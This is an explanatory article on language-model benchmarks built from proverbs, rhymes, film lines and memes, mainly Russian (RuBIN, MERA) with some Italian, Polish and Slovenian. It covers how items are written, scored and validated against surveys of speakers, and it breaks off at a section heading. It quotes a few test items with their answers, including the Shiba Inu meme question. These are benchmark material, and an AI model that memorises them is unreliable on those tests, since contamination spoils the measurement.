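# Proverbs, nursery rhymes, film quotes and memes as tests of language models

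## Why test a language model on proverbs, rhymes, film lines and memes?

Language models are computer programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. Researchers compare these models using benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers. The best-known benchmarks cover mathematics, science or programming. A smaller group, mostly from 2025 and 2026, covers expressions that people in a given country pick up without studying them: proverbs, nursery rhymes, lines from films, and memes (phrases or pictures that people copy and vary until nearly everyone recognises them).

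The simplest questions give the start of an expression and ask for the end. The answer to "Familiarity breeds..." is "contempt", and the answer to "Jack and Jill went up the hill to fetch a pail of..." is "water". An English speaker completes both without thinking. The same speaker could also explain that the proverb means we lose respect for what we know too well, whereas the rhyme has no moral to explain.

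Listeners have to do a little more to understand a film line. "Vague doubts torment me" comes from *Ivan Vasilievich Changes Profession*, a 1973 Soviet comedy. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (Zamaraeva, Martínez and Gómez-Rodríguez, 2026) explains that Russians now say it about something like a shaky business deal, and that the joke is in using such pompous words for an everyday worry. A Russian listener recognizes the film at once and laughs. One question in MERA's *RUBIN*, a test of Russian catchphrases introduced in *RuBIN* (Lazukova and Piontkovskaya, 2026), asks which reaction, from a video of a Shiba Inu dog falling into a river, became a meme about failure. The answer is "This is a fiasco, bro", which anyone who remembers the clip can give without working anything out.

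### How the questions work and how evaluators mark them

A model acquires most of what it knows in pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, when it learns to predict the next piece of text in a large corpus. A question about how a proverb ends is therefore very close to the task the model trained on.

An item is one question with its accepted answer. Many items are multiple-choice, and their wrong options, which have to look plausible, are called distractors. Distractors are harder to write than one might think. In the dog item, all three are long descriptive sentences, one of them about a smile that symbolises optimism, while the right answer is a short exclamation. A test-taker who has never seen the clip could pick the exclamation because it sounds like something people say.

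Even with good distractors, blind guessing earns points. The score to expect from it is the chance level, 25% with four options. Suppose that a model knows a share *k* of the items and guesses at random among *n* options on all the others. Its expected score *p* is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*, and solving for *k* gives the correction for guessing:

*k* = (*p* − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)

Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, put 3,300 four-option quiz questions to 30 models in six languages. On the French version, Aya Expanse 32B answered 69% correctly and OLMo 3 7B 34%, a ratio of about two. Correcting for guessing gives (0.69 − 0.25)/0.75, or 59%, and (0.34 − 0.25)/0.75, or 12%, a ratio of nearly five. The correction never changes the order of models on a single test, but it helps in judging how far a score is above chance and in comparing tests with different numbers of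 options. It crudely assumes that a test-taker either knows the answer or has no idea. Someone who rules out two wrong options on style alone has a one in two chance of guessing correctly, and the formula counts the extra correct answers as knowledge.

Marking is easy when the answer is a letter. A script extracts the letter from the model's reply and compares it with the answer key, and the share of letters that match is the exact match score. Some evaluators don't use a reply. Mosolova and Seddah, for example, computed the probability the model assigned to each of the four options and took the most probable one as its answer.

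Free-form answers are harder to grade because a right answer can have many wordings. Evaluators often use an LLM judge, a second language model that compares each answer with the accepted one and grades it. The grading method can change a score considerably. In *Do Open Large Language Models Know What, Where, and When?*, Kuznetsova, Byzov and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 2,600 questions from a Russian quiz game in which teams have one minute to solve a riddle-like question. The best model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, scored 25.5% by exact match and 32.4% by LLM judge. For example, it gave the national motto of Switzerland in Latin, while the answer key had "One for all and all for one". In an earlier check on 260 answers, the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with human annotators at a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

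A score of 32.4% is hard to interpret without a human baseline, which is the score of people who take the same test under stated conditions. Those conditions are always worth checking. In the Russian quiz, the human baseline was 45.8%, but that is an average over many teams whose members could confer, while each model answered alone. Kuznetsova and colleagues warn against treating the two numbers as equivalent. People and models also differ in which questions they find hard. The correlation between the teams' success on a question and the model's was only about 0.19.

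### What evaluators hope to learn

The simplest reason is that people constantly allude to this material, usually without saying so. *Evaluating Polish linguistic and cultural competency in large language models* (Dadas, Grębowiec and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model can write fluent Polish and still misread a text that refers to folklore or pop culture. According to RuBIN's documentation, such mistakes would cause problems in chatbots, document processing, machine translation, and the adaptation of products for a Russian public. Tests with quite different aims also include this kind of material. The conversations in *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian benchmark of what a model remembers about its user, contain proverbs, folk sayings and literary allusions because real Russian conversations do.

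A second motive is dissatisfaction with translated tests. Translation is the cheap way to get a benchmark in a new language, but it keeps the cultural references of the original. Some evidence suggests that this matters even where culture should be irrelevant. *Lost in Cultural Translation* (Karim, Karim et al., 2025) moved school arithmetic problems into six unfamiliar cultural settings without changing the arithmetic. The accuracy of all 14 models fell, by 0.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by as much as 5.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. These losses are small, and the models have since had successors, but a translated test that kept the original names and settings would not have revealed them.

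Fixed expressions fare worse because their exact wording is lost in translation. *CresOWLve* (2026), a collection of creative puzzles, screened its Russian material for puzzles that depend on idioms, sayings or set expressions that don't work in translation. This is sensible for a puzzle set meant to work in English, but if every multilingual benchmark does the same, nobody tests that part of the language.

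Another reason is saturation, which occurs when the best models score so high on a test that it no longer separates them. The AI Alliance (2026) gave this as its reason for rebuilding its Russian leaderboard as MERA Text 2.0, with culture-specific tests among the additions. Saturation alone would justify any harder test, including harder mathematics, but models also seem to have a gap in popular culture that academic questions do not reveal. All 30 models in Mosolova and Seddah's study picked the right diameter for the golden sphere at Auroville, a township in India, but only four correctly identified what is on the pin that Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, gets from a merchant. Across the whole set, the models did well on history, geography and mathematics and clearly worse on films, music and celebrities. None of the 30 had more than 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers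 inside a model), so the gap may well be narrower in the strongest systems of late 2026.

Builders of national models use these tests to find out what a model gains from training on local text. On the Polish benchmark of Dadas and colleagues, the Polish model Bielik 2.3 scored more than 40 points above Mistral 7B, the model Bielik's builders started from.

### When the missing fact spoils the reasoning

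In *LlaMa meets Cheburashka* (2024), Lifar, Protsenko and colleagues tried to find out whether a model that reasons well still needs to know things like old cartoons. (Cheburashka is a big-eared creature from Soviet children's books and films.) They gave Llama 3 405B, then among the largest models with freely downloadable weights, 416 questions from "What? Where? When?", the quiz game that Kuznetsova and colleagues used a year later. According to *MERA* (2024), which includes a set of such questions, they usually depend on Russian culture and history but also require the player to analyse clues, form hypotheses and choose among them.

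The model's Russian and reasoning were good, but its results suffered considerably, which Lifar and colleagues attribute to poor knowledge of culture-specific facts. They also tried several ways of organising the reasoning, including some that used multiple instances of the model on a question, and gained 6% in overall accuracy over plain step-by-step reasoning. The choice of method mattered for questions of medium difficulty, where the model had the knowledge it needed but could not answer immediately. This is roughly what one would expect, since discussion among copies of a model cannot supply a fact that none of them has.

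The larger study of 2025 partly supports this reading. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking got 48.7% of the technology questions right, while even the strongest models rarely passed 27% on cinema, games and sports. But reasoning also limited the scores. The Thinking model scored 32.4% overall, compared with 20.3% for the version without extended reasoning. No model scored above 17% on questions that ask the player to restore a missing word or letter, which often involve wordplay. I would therefore not read a low quiz score as a measure of cultural knowledge alone, because a model can get an answer wrong by lacking the fact or by failing to make the inference. Completing a proverb with its last word cut off is a much less interesting question, but it needs hardly any inference.

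### Older tests of the same kind

Psychologists were testing people with proverbs more than a century ago. *Verbal Abstraction in Psychiatric Illness* (Gorham, 1961) traces the practice to a 1906 German study of intelligence testing. A year later, the psychologist Karl Bühler recommended proverbs because they interest the subject and demand full concentration. Donald Gorham published his Proverbs Test in 1956, and *Adding a Piece to the Puzzle?* calls it the best-known standardised test of proverb comprehension in the English-speaking world.

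The Gorham Proverbs test, described in *Relationship Between Scores on the Gorham Proverbs* (Primeau, 1989), was meant to help distinguish people with schizophrenia from other psychiatric patients. The multiple-choice form has 40 items, takes less than half an hour, and requires the subject to turn the concrete image in a proverb into a general statement. Abstract and concrete answers get separate scores, so wrong choices are informative too. *Formal Thought Disorder and Self-Disorder* gives an example of a concrete answer from a proverb test. "A thief believes everybody steals" means that people ascribe their own faults to others, but one patient explained it as "people who break the law believe that it is normal", which is still only about crime.

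*Irony and Proverb Comprehension in Schizophrenia* points out that people find proverbs they already know much easier to interpret. A good answer on a psychologist's proverb test may therefore come from remembering an explanation rather than from abstract thought. This is a greater concern with a language model, whose training data may include the proverb and its explanation many times.

The other source of these tests is education. In *Cultural Literacy* (1987), the American professor of English E. D. Hirsch argued that reading depends on a stock of shared information, and that schools had stopped teaching it. Olson (1987) reports in an *Education Week* article on the book, also titled *Cultural Literacy*, that Hirsch and two colleagues listed nearly 5,000 names, dates, phrases and texts that literate Americans know. The list includes "Familiarity breeds contempt", acid rain and the Gettysburg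 Address. Hirsch thought this knowledge was shallow. He wrote that most literate people know who Falstaff is, but few can name the plays in which he appears.

Hirsch also collected a human baseline. Olson (1987), in *Hirsch Defends Cultural-Literacy List*, reports that Hirsch mailed a multiple-choice test based on the list to 600 lawyers, assuming that lawyers are literate. More than 300 returned it, and their average score was 92 out of 100. Hirsch took this as confirmation, though lawyers who expected to do badly had little reason to reply. He also foresaw that critics would call the list undemocratic or intolerant of minority cultures, and anyone who draws up a benchmark of "what everybody knows" can expect the same complaint.

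### Wording, meaning and use

Gorham wanted to see whether patients could work out what a proverb means, while Hirsch wanted to know whether readers had come across a phrase before. Benchmarks for language models draw on both approaches, so depending on the item, a right answer can show that a model has worked out the meaning or only that it has seen the phrase.

A correct answer can show that a language model can recall an expression's wording, explain its meaning or use it aptly. To test recall, an evaluator can give the model "familiarity breeds" and check that it produces "contempt". To test meaning, the evaluator can ask for an explanation or for the right paraphrase among four. Apt use would mean applying the proverb to two friends who have shared a flat for too long, but not to two strangers who dislike each other on sight, or translating it so that a foreign reader gets the same effect.

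People can know the words of a rhyme or proverb without knowing what it means, and the reverse. Children recite "Little Miss Muffet" for years with no idea what a tuffet is, while a foreigner can often guess the meaning of a proverb from its image without ever having heard the original words.

There is also recent evidence that strong models can understand what a line means without using it well. Zamaraeva and colleagues had models translate the subtitles of five Soviet comedies and looked at 71 lines that Russian viewers had named as favourites. In one line, a kindergarten director playing the wolf in a children's show introduces himself with a mock-threatening rhymed couplet. Without help, Claude Opus 5.5 got the meaning right but lost the rhyme. When it was given a short explanation of the line that a human expert had approved, it rhymed "grim and gruff" with "I know my stuff". Such explanations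 also improved GPT-6 Sol's translations. The translations improved less when the models had to search the web for the famous lines and write the explanations themselves.

So these models could apply a meaning better than they could find it. An earlier benchmark built from novels had suggested the opposite, since models that showed the relevant cultural knowledge when questioned directly often failed to apply it when they translated. Zamaraeva and colleagues, who discuss this benchmark, suggest that both results can be right because a question about a particular passage already directs the model to what it needs to find. A phrase-completion item, which gives the start of a fixed expression and asks for its ending, does the same, because the gap at the end signals that there is something to recall.

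## How is such a benchmark built, step by step?

RuBIN, the source of the question about the Shiba Inu, began as one team's internal test. Podolskiy, Molokov and colleagues trained Gamayun, a small model with a focus on Russian, and wanted to know how much it had learned about Russian culture (*Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery*, 2025). INCLUDE, an existing test in 44 languages, did not help them much because its Russian part contained a lot of material such as driving exams and medical protocols, so they wrote 5,000 multiple-choice questions. Two members of the team, Polina Lazukova and Irina Piontkovskaya, presented the benchmark at LREC, a conference on language resources, in May 2026. A small part of it is now included in MERA's public leaderboard.

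### Choosing phrases and turning them into questions

The phrases came from folklore collections, songbooks, online meme encyclopedias, sites that collect slang, and articles about popular films and cartoons. MERA sorts the questions into songs, proverbs, slang, films, riddles, tongue twisters, memes, poems, cartoons and "others". Where possible, each question also includes the year its phrase appeared or was most popular.

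A phrase's appearance in one of these sources is weak evidence that people know it. Someone writing about a much-loved film will pick lines that readers recognise, but a folklorist has good reason to print a proverb that only one village ever used. Zamaraeva and colleagues instead used a poll in which an internet user asked hundreds of subscribers for the most memorable lines of each film. A line needed a minimum share of the votes to enter the study. This works well for five comedies but would be slow for 5,000 phrases of every kind, so the RuBIN team collected phrases first and tested them on people afterwards.

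Many of the questions use the template "How does the phrase end?" These are quick to write because the compiler only has to cut off the end of a phrase and keep it as the answer. The team wanted native speakers to be able to answer without looking anything up. The template suits proverbs, songs and poems, but single slang words and funny videos have no ending to cut off, so some questions, like the one about the dog, ask about something else. A label in the data marks the phrase-completion items, so an evaluator could report the two scores separately.

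Where the compiler cuts the proverb also matters. In the Russian proverb *Bez truda ne vytashchish i rybku iz pruda* ("without effort you won't pull even a little fish out of a pond"), the last word rhymes with *truda*. If only that word is missing, anyone who expects a rhyme has a strong hint. The wrong options would have to rhyme too, or the question would partly test the ability to spot a rhyme.

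Podolskiy and colleagues kept the questions out of Gamayun's pretraining data but assumed that the phrases themselves would appear in ordinary Russian web pages. The test was meant to show whether a model had learned the phrases from such pages. Gamayun scored 35.2% in December 2025, the highest of eight small models.

### Wrong answers written by a language model

Each of the 5,000 questions needs three distractors, or wrong options, which makes 15,000 in total, a lot to write by hand. The distractors also have to help separate those who know the answer from those who don't, and Lazukova and Piontkovskaya criticise earlier benchmarks for uninformative ones that do little of this. They had a language model, Qwen2.5-14B, write the distractors and had people check them.

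The checkers looked at topic, style, plausibility and grammatical agreement, and made sure that no distractor matched the right answer. Agreement matters more in Russian than in English. The word *iz* ("out of") requires a particular form of the noun after it, so *pruda* fits the proverb but *reka*, the dictionary form of "river", does not. A Russian speaker could therefore reject *reka* without knowing the proverb.

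The dog question went through this process. These are its options, in translation:

| Option | Translation | Words in the Russian |
|---|---|---|
| А | It was a classic smile after the fall, symbolising optimism about new opportunities | 11 |
| Б | The dog's deflector-like way of licking itself after falling, as if ignoring it all | 15 |
| В | The dog's sudden flight from the water, showing its skill at escaping problems quickly | 12 |
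| Г (correct) | This is a fiasco, bro | 3 |

The right answer is short, sounds like speech, and is the only option in slang. One of the other options includes "deflector-like", which is as odd in Russian as it is in English. The meaning is an even plainer clue, because the question asks for a meme about failures and a fiasco is a failure. Someone who has never seen the clip could answer correctly from that alone.

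Better distractors would have been other short things someone might say when a dog falls into a river. We can't judge how common this problem is from a single published example, especially one that MERA classes as easy. But the example shows that an item can pass a check on style and plausibility and still have a right answer that stands out at a glance. Phrase-completion items are probably less prone to this problem, because every option has to fit the same gap.

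Right answers can also be more common in text than wrong ones, a clue that is harder for a human checker to notice. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026) tested this in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, using factual exam questions in biological psychology, immunopharmacology and school science. For each question, they combined the options into one search query, leaving out the question itself, and retrieved the closest passages from Wikipedia and other collections. They then assigned each passage to the option it most resembled. Right answers had more passages than distractors did. With Wikipedia as the collection, always choosing the option with the most passages gave scores up to 9.0% above random guessing.

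When Zotos and colleagues had language models write new distractors for the same exams, these often showed similar patterns to the experts' distractors. By this measure, using model-written distractors may do no special harm in an exam. They could do more harm when the options are whole catchphrases. The wrong options in an immunology question are usually real terms from textbooks, but the sentence about the dog's optimistic smile probably didn't exist until Qwen wrote it. Since "This is a fiasco, bro" is all over the Russian internet, a model could choose it because the wording is more familiar, without using the question.

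Option length can also count against a model. *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length* (2025) used GPT-4o to lengthen either the right option or the wrong ones in existing tests, without adding helpful information, to see whether models favour long options. As the title indicates, they generally coped badly with the changes. A model that favours long options would tend to avoid the three-word answer to the dog question. The same flaw could therefore raise one model's score and lower another's for reasons unrelated to Russian memes.

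An easy check is to give a model the options without the question. Zotos and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Balepur and colleagues in which models tested this way generally did better than chance. On a RuBIN-style test, any score clearly above 25% on the options alone would not come from an ability to answer the question.

### What the test on native speakers decided

The RuBIN team then gave the questions to people through Yandex Tasks, a crowdsourcing service. The participants were native speakers aged 20 or over who were Russian citizens living in Russia. Questions with at least half of their answers correct went into a subset called RUBIN-Easy, which contains 4,216 of the 5,000 questions. The other 784 counted as hard. MERA's test has 783 questions, drawn mainly from the hard group, and five easy ones that serve as worked examples.

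Fifty per cent accuracy is a low bar for common knowledge, because a phrase could count as easy when only about a third of the respondents knew it. The correction for guessing, which applies to people answering one question as well as to a model answering many, gives (0.50 − 0.25)/0.75, or one third. If two thirds of the respondents knew a phrase, accuracy should be about 75%, and if nine in ten knew it, about 92.5%.

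The one-third figure depends on blind guessing. More generally, if *p* is the accuracy and *g* is the chance that someone who doesn't know the answer still picks it, the share who know it is

*k* = (*p* − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

If the style of the options lets everyone rule out two of them, *g* is one half, and we would expect 50% accuracy even if nobody knew the phrase. If one distractor is so tempting that everyone who doesn't know the answer picks it, *g* is zero, and 50% accuracy means that half the respondents knew the phrase. The same line at 50% can therefore correspond to quite different levels of knowledge, depending on how well Qwen and the checkers did their work.

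Some questions below the line may still test shared culture. Suppose every respondent under 35 knows a meme, no older respondent does, and the younger group makes up 30% of the sample. If the older respondents guess among four options, accuracy would be 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.25, or 47.5%, and the meme would count as hard even though a whole generation shares it. A chatbot with users of all ages ought to understand it. Accuracy by age group would identify such cases, and the years attached to the phrases would also help.

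But this selection conflicts with the original purpose. Lazukova and Piontkovskaya describe RuBIN as questions about phrases widely known in Russian culture, while MERA's version consists mostly of questions that native speakers got wrong more often than right. A high score on those questions is better evidence of wide reading than of the everyday knowledge that most Russians share. The selection also makes comparison with people misleading. Average human accuracy on the hard questions is below 50% because they were chosen that way, so a model that scored 55% on them would beat the average respondent but might still do worse than that person on the other 4,216 questions.

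Some questions will also be in the hard group because they are faulty. If the answer key is wrong, everyone who knows the phrase loses the point. If 60% of respondents know it and the rest guess blindly, only a quarter of the guessers, or 10% of all respondents, will choose the option in the key. Nearly every faulty question about a well-known phrase will therefore end up in the hard group, which concentrates the errors there. If 2% of the original 5,000 questions had wrong keys and all 100 fell into the hard group, they would make up 13% of it, and a model that knew every phrase would score about 87%. The 2% is only an illustration, but even a careful team could easily make that many mistakes in a set of this size.

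Sayings with more than one common wording have a similar effect. In English, many people end "red sky at night" with "sailor's delight", and many others with "shepherd's delight". If one is the listed answer, a language model asked for a plausible wrong ending might well produce the other, and a checker who grew up with only one version wouldn't notice the error. Respondents would then split between two correct answers.

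A wrong answer key can show up as accuracy far below chance, which means that something is drawing people to another option. That option may be a very good distractor or a common misquotation, but it may also be the real answer. Anyone cleaning up the hard set could start with the questions where most respondents agreed on the same "wrong" option.

Chance will also have moved some questions across the line, especially if few people answered each one. If 60% of Russians know a phrase, the expected accuracy is 70%. Such a phrase would still fall below half about 16% of the time with five respondents per question, but only about 2% of the time with 20.

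Benchmark builders usually defend keeping only hard questions as a way to avoid saturation. The AI Alliance used the same reasoning for the mathematics leaderboard it launched in July 2026. One of its sets, Luzitania, contains only problems that current open models solve inconsistently, and anyone who doubts an answer can work through the mathematics again. RuBIN instead selected questions that people failed to answer, which may be a poor guide to what is difficult for models. In the Russian quiz that Kuznetsova and colleagues studied, difficulty for people was only weakly related to difficulty for models. An obscure proverb may be hard for people but easy for a model if a dozen websites each have a page about it.

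### How MERA Text 2.0 uses the questions

The AI Alliance launched MERA Text 2.0 on 1 September 2026 with 12 new tests in four categories: Human-Centric, Culture-Specific, Agentic and Reasoning. RuBIN is in the Culture-Specific category with SAGE and RussianRegions. In SAGE, a model must correct real Russian texts without changing their meaning or style. RussianRegions covers words that people use only in certain parts of Russia.

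All 12 test sets are private. This lowers the risk of contamination, where test questions and their answers appear in a model's training data, but a proverb used in a private question can still be in that data.

Another MERA test, *Riddles*, takes a stricter approach. It has 500 classic riddles from books and websites and 500 new ones that are not available online, and only the new ones count on the leaderboard. One of them is "Earrings for simpletons", and the answer is "noodles". To solve it, you have to think of the Russian idiom "to hang noodles on someone's ears", which means to fool them. RuBIN also contains riddles, but this approach would not work for its whole collection, because nobody has heard a newly written proverb.

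Every model on the leaderboard is tested under the same protocol. MERA introduced fixed conditions because results can't be compared when developers test their own models, each by their own method. RuBIN has five versions of the instructions, one of which opens with "Please help me", and each question comes with just one of them. The versions are spread almost evenly over the 783 questions, so a model that does worse with one wording loses little overall. The team does not tune the instructions to particular models, and it keeps the settings and logs so that others can repeat the run.

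Even with 783 questions, a model's score on RuBIN depends partly on which questions happened to be chosen. For a model that gets about half of them right, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/783), or 1.8 percentage points. A lead of one or two points is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

MERA gives both an exact match score and a score from an LLM judge. For exact match, the model has to finish with the word "Answer" and a letter. The judge awards 1 for a correct and complete answer, 0.5 for a partly correct one, and 0 otherwise. Half marks make sense for free answers, but it is unclear how they would apply to a single letter. The judge is probably most useful when a model names the right phrase but omits the required last line. If a model's judge score is much higher than its exact match score, the problem is probably with following instructions rather than knowledge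 of Russian culture.

MERA's *RussianRegions* has an additional score that is much harder to earn by guessing. Linguists wrote its 603 questions, and several can be about the same regional word. A model gets credit for the word only if it answers all of them correctly. Blind guessing would get three four-option questions all right once in 64 attempts, compared with once in four for a single question. RuBIN has no such score. Adding one would mean writing several questions about each phrase, for instance about its ending, its meaning and a situation where it fits.

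Finally, the team combines the test scores within each category by a geometric mean. For *n* tests with scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, it is

*G* = (*s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

Scores of 80, 80 and 40 have a geometric mean of 63.5, compared with an ordinary mean of 66.7. The AI Alliance chose the geometric mean so that a strong result on one test cannot fully make up for a weak one on another. It also gives more weight to gains on weaker tests. Improving the 40 to 50 raises the geometric mean by 4.9 points, but improving one of the 80s to 90 raises it by only 2.5. Either change would raise an ordinary mean by 3.3.

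The category score is a geometric mean of three tests, so a model's weakest test affects it most. If that test is RuBIN, which is quite possible given how the questions were chosen, RuBIN's faults count for more than a third of the result. A model that knew none of the phrases would still get about 25% on RuBIN by guessing, and with 80 on each of the other two tests its category score would be 54.3. If RuBIN's score were first corrected for guessing, both that score and the category score would be zero.

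## How do evaluators establish that an item is really common knowledge?

Folklorists faced this question long before anyone tested language models. They call the set of proverbs and sayings that most members of a community know the paremiological minimum, after paremiology, the study of proverbs. The Soviet folklorist Grigorii Permyakov introduced the idea in the 1970s and looked for the Russian minimum by surveying people in and around Moscow. He died in 1983, having published little about the results. Permyakov's widow let the Estonian folklorist Arvo Krikmann study the original questionnaires, which he analysed in *Паремиологические эксперименты Г.Л. Пермякова* (1986).

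### Permyakov's two questionnaires

The first questionnaire was a booklet of 1,494 sayings that Permyakov thought might be widely known, including proverbs, riddles, omens, tongue twisters, toasts, curses and political slogans. Respondents marked the ones they did not know. In the 246 usable replies, the average person knew 1,322 of 1,491 sayings, or 89%, and 252 sayings were familiar to everybody.

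People filling in such a list can easily exaggerate what they know, to themselves as well as to the folklorist. The second questionnaire made this harder by giving only the beginnings of about 540 sayings and asking respondents to write the rest, as today's phrase-completion items do. The 99 people whose replies were usable averaged 87%. One would expect an average well above 90%, because most of these sayings had been familiar to at least 90% of the first group. Krikmann attributes the lower result mainly to the harder task. Only 80 of the sayings were completed by all 99 people.

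Completion doesn't suit every kind of saying. Toasts and curses were among the best-known items in the first questionnaire, but Permyakov had to leave many of them out because they were too short to cut in two.

### A repeat fifty years later

Kotova, Boeva and colleagues (2023), in *Паремиологический минимум русских пословиц 2022 года*, repeated the exercise with an online form in 2021 and 2022. They asked 340 native speakers to complete 581 proverbs, 500 of them from a dictionary that included Permyakov's minimum. The team then reviewed the answers by hand to decide which endings to accept as variants.

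Many of the old proverbs are still very familiar, and 337 of the 340 people could finish the one about the little fish and the pond. But only 14 produced *Mir tesen* ("it's a small world"), although Russians say it all the time. The cue is probably the reason, because *mir* means both "world" and "peace" and someone who sees only that word could continue in many ways. Only 12 people produced "love is blind", while 333 completed another proverb that begins with "love", about falling for a goat. A low score can therefore mean that the opening words do not identify the expression, and a language model given the same words would have the same problem.

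Kotova and colleagues count a proverb as active if at least 15% of respondents completed it, which is far below "most members of a community". "To buy a cat in a bag", the Russian equivalent of buying a pig in a poke, only just qualified, with 52 people completing it. The threshold is also lower than RuBIN's 50% accuracy. After allowing for blind guessing, 50% accuracy means that about a third of respondents knew the phrase. Hardly anyone can guess the ending of a proverb they don't know, so 15% completion means that little more than 15% of respondents knew it. Anyone who takes items from a published minimum list should check the percentage for each proverb.

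### How much the method matters

Grzybek, in *Fundamentals of Slovenian Paremiology*, distinguishes several ways to find out which proverbs people know. Researchers can ask respondents to write down whatever proverbs come to mind, but respondents rarely get beyond 30 to 50, because people tend to remember a proverb when a situation calls for it. Researchers can also show them complete proverbs and ask whether they know each one, or how well, or give them the beginning of a proverb and ask for the end.

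Two Slovenian studies tested knowledge of the same 100 proverbs in different ways. In 1972 and 1973, the ethnologist Marija Makarovič and her associates showed the complete proverbs to 64 people, who said they knew 51% of them on average. Grzybek later gave only the beginnings to 103 native speakers, who completed 36% in a recognisable form. Some of the difference may be due to the decades between the studies, since people may know fewer of these proverbs now. But the order of the proverbs from best to least known hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean exactly the same order.

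An evaluator who only wants the 100 best-known proverbs from a longer list can probably just ask people which ones they recognise. Asking them to complete each proverb is better for finding out what share of people know it, or for comparing people with a model that has to complete it.

### What benchmark builders do instead

Most benchmark builders have not run a survey of either kind. The table compares five benchmarks with RuBIN. PLCC is the Polish benchmark by Dadas and colleagues, MIDAS is a collection of idioms in six languages, and the Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark takes its items from schoolbooks. *Easy to Complete, Hard to Choose* (Mensa, Zane and colleagues, 2025) introduced ProverbIT, a set of 100 Italian proverbs. WISDOM is by far the largest, with 39,838 proverbs in 30 languages and regional varieties (Chafik, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026).

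| Benchmark | Where the items came from | Grounds for thinking that people know them | Survey of speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProverbIT | Published list of 200 common proverbs | Choice of three native-speaking authors | No |
| PLCC | Questions written by hand | Authors' judgement | No |
| MIDAS | Scraped web pages and e-books, cleaned by a language model | Review by native speakers | No |
| WISDOM | Mostly printed and online collections, with some oral tradition | Judgement of native-speaking annotators | No |
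| Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark | Schoolbooks | Schools teach the material | No |
| RuBIN | Folklore collections, songbooks, meme encyclopedias and other websites | Answers from crowdworkers | Yes |

ProverbIT kept the half of a list of common proverbs that seemed most used. It also cut each proverb by hand at a point where the beginning made sense and allowed only one clear ending, which should prevent the problem with *Mir tesen*. I think this is good enough for very familiar proverbs, but it is less reliable for moderately familiar ones. If half of all Italians know a proverb, three randomly chosen Italians will all know it one time in eight (0.5³), and if 80% know it, about half the time. Three colleagues are also not a random sample. They probably read many of the same books at school, so they are likely to know, and not know, the same proverbs.

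Evaluators could consider what other people know as well as what they know themselves. A survey of 100 people would be enough to show how well they do this. If 80% of people know a proverb, the standard error would be √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 percentage points, which is small enough to identify any proverbs that only half the population knows.

WISDOM contains almost 40,000 proverbs, too many for a survey of speakers to be practical. Instead, 14 native-speaking experts checked that each proverb was a conventional expression in their language or dialect, initially with one expert per proverb. Second annotators later checked samples of 100 from nine of the languages and dialects. They agreed with the first on the proverb's category 56% of the time on average, and on its English equivalent 76% of the time. These figures measure how reliable the labels are, but not whether a second speaker had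 heard the proverb.

However, a survey of only the items used for testing would be manageable. Chafik and colleagues tested models' explanations on 100 random proverbs from each subset, and Grzybek gave the same number of proverbs to 103 Slovenes. Without such a survey, a model's failure to explain a Kuwaiti proverb might mean that it lacks something most Kuwaitis know, or that hardly anyone in Kuwait knows the proverb either. This matters less if the aim is to test interpretation. An obscure proverb may even be better for that, since a model is less likely to have memorised an explanation.

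Schoolbooks are another kind of evidence, since a whole age group has probably met a proverb if it is in a book that every pupil uses. But adults forget a lot of what they learned at school, and older people may have used other books. Schoolbooks can also miss well-known film quotes and memes, since few schools teach them.

PLCC uses hand-written questions, which can cover things that no list contains, but its standard is then the question writers' own idea of what a competent Pole knows. Hirsch's list had the same weakness, although he did send some lawyers a test based on it.

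### Several accepted wordings

Grzybek's results show that the wording in a book can be unreliable. Of the 3,720 completions he counted as familiar, 42% differed from the version in Makarovič's collection. For the Slovenian version of "don't look a gift horse in the mouth", 43 people gave the same wording, 22 gave the one in the collection, and the others who knew the proverb gave a dozen other wordings. For "do not praise the day before evening", 32 people gave the expected ending and 66 wrote "before night".

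The clearest case is the proverb about people who do not work, which ends in *naj tudi ne je* ("should not eat either") in the collection. One of 103 people gave that ending, while 86 wrote *naj ne je* ("should not eat"). Exact-match scoring would mark all 86 wrong.

Many evaluators therefore allow small differences. Mensa and colleagues submit each beginning three times and accept a completion if its similarity to the expected ending is above 0.8 at least twice. They use a standard comparison from the programming language Python, which calculates

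*similarity* = 2*M*/*T*

where *M* is the number of characters in matching stretches and *T* is the total number of characters in both texts. Counting spaces, *naj tudi ne je* has 14 characters and *naj ne je* has 9, all of which match. The similarity is 18/23, or 0.78, so the most common Slovenian ending would still fail.

Lowering the threshold would create a different problem, because counting letters isn't a reliable way to distinguish a variant from a mistake. One of the ProverbIT proverbs is *A buon intenditor, poche parole* ("to a wise man, few words"). *Molte parole* ("many words") means the opposite of the correct ending but has a similarity of 0.75 to it, almost as high as the harmless Slovenian variant.

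Multiple-choice questions avoid typed answers, but the wrong options can still include a real variant of the proverb. In the main ProverbIT task, none of the four endings is meant to be right, and the model should choose "None of the other answers". One of the four is always a literal synonym of the real ending. For the Slovenian proverb about praising the day, "before night" would seem a good synonym to someone who knew only the version with "evening", even though most people say "before night". The ProverbIT instructions ask for the exact proverb, but this helps only if there is just one exact version, and no one can be sure of that without asking people from different places.

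Variants also make familiarity hard to measure. Kotova and colleagues included two versions of a proverb about a louse-ridden man who can talk only about the bathhouse. The versions differ mainly in the preposition used for "about". Half of the respondents completed one version but only 14.7% completed the other, so the proverb appears in both the minimum and the list of rarely used proverbs.

Evaluators could do better by first running a completion survey, having a native speaker remove common mistakes, and then accepting every remaining ending that a reasonable number of people gave. Grzybek's classification, which works roughly this way, counts a response with changed word order, grammar or vocabulary as familiar if the underlying proverb is the same, and separates such responses from invented endings.

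### Region, age and who answers

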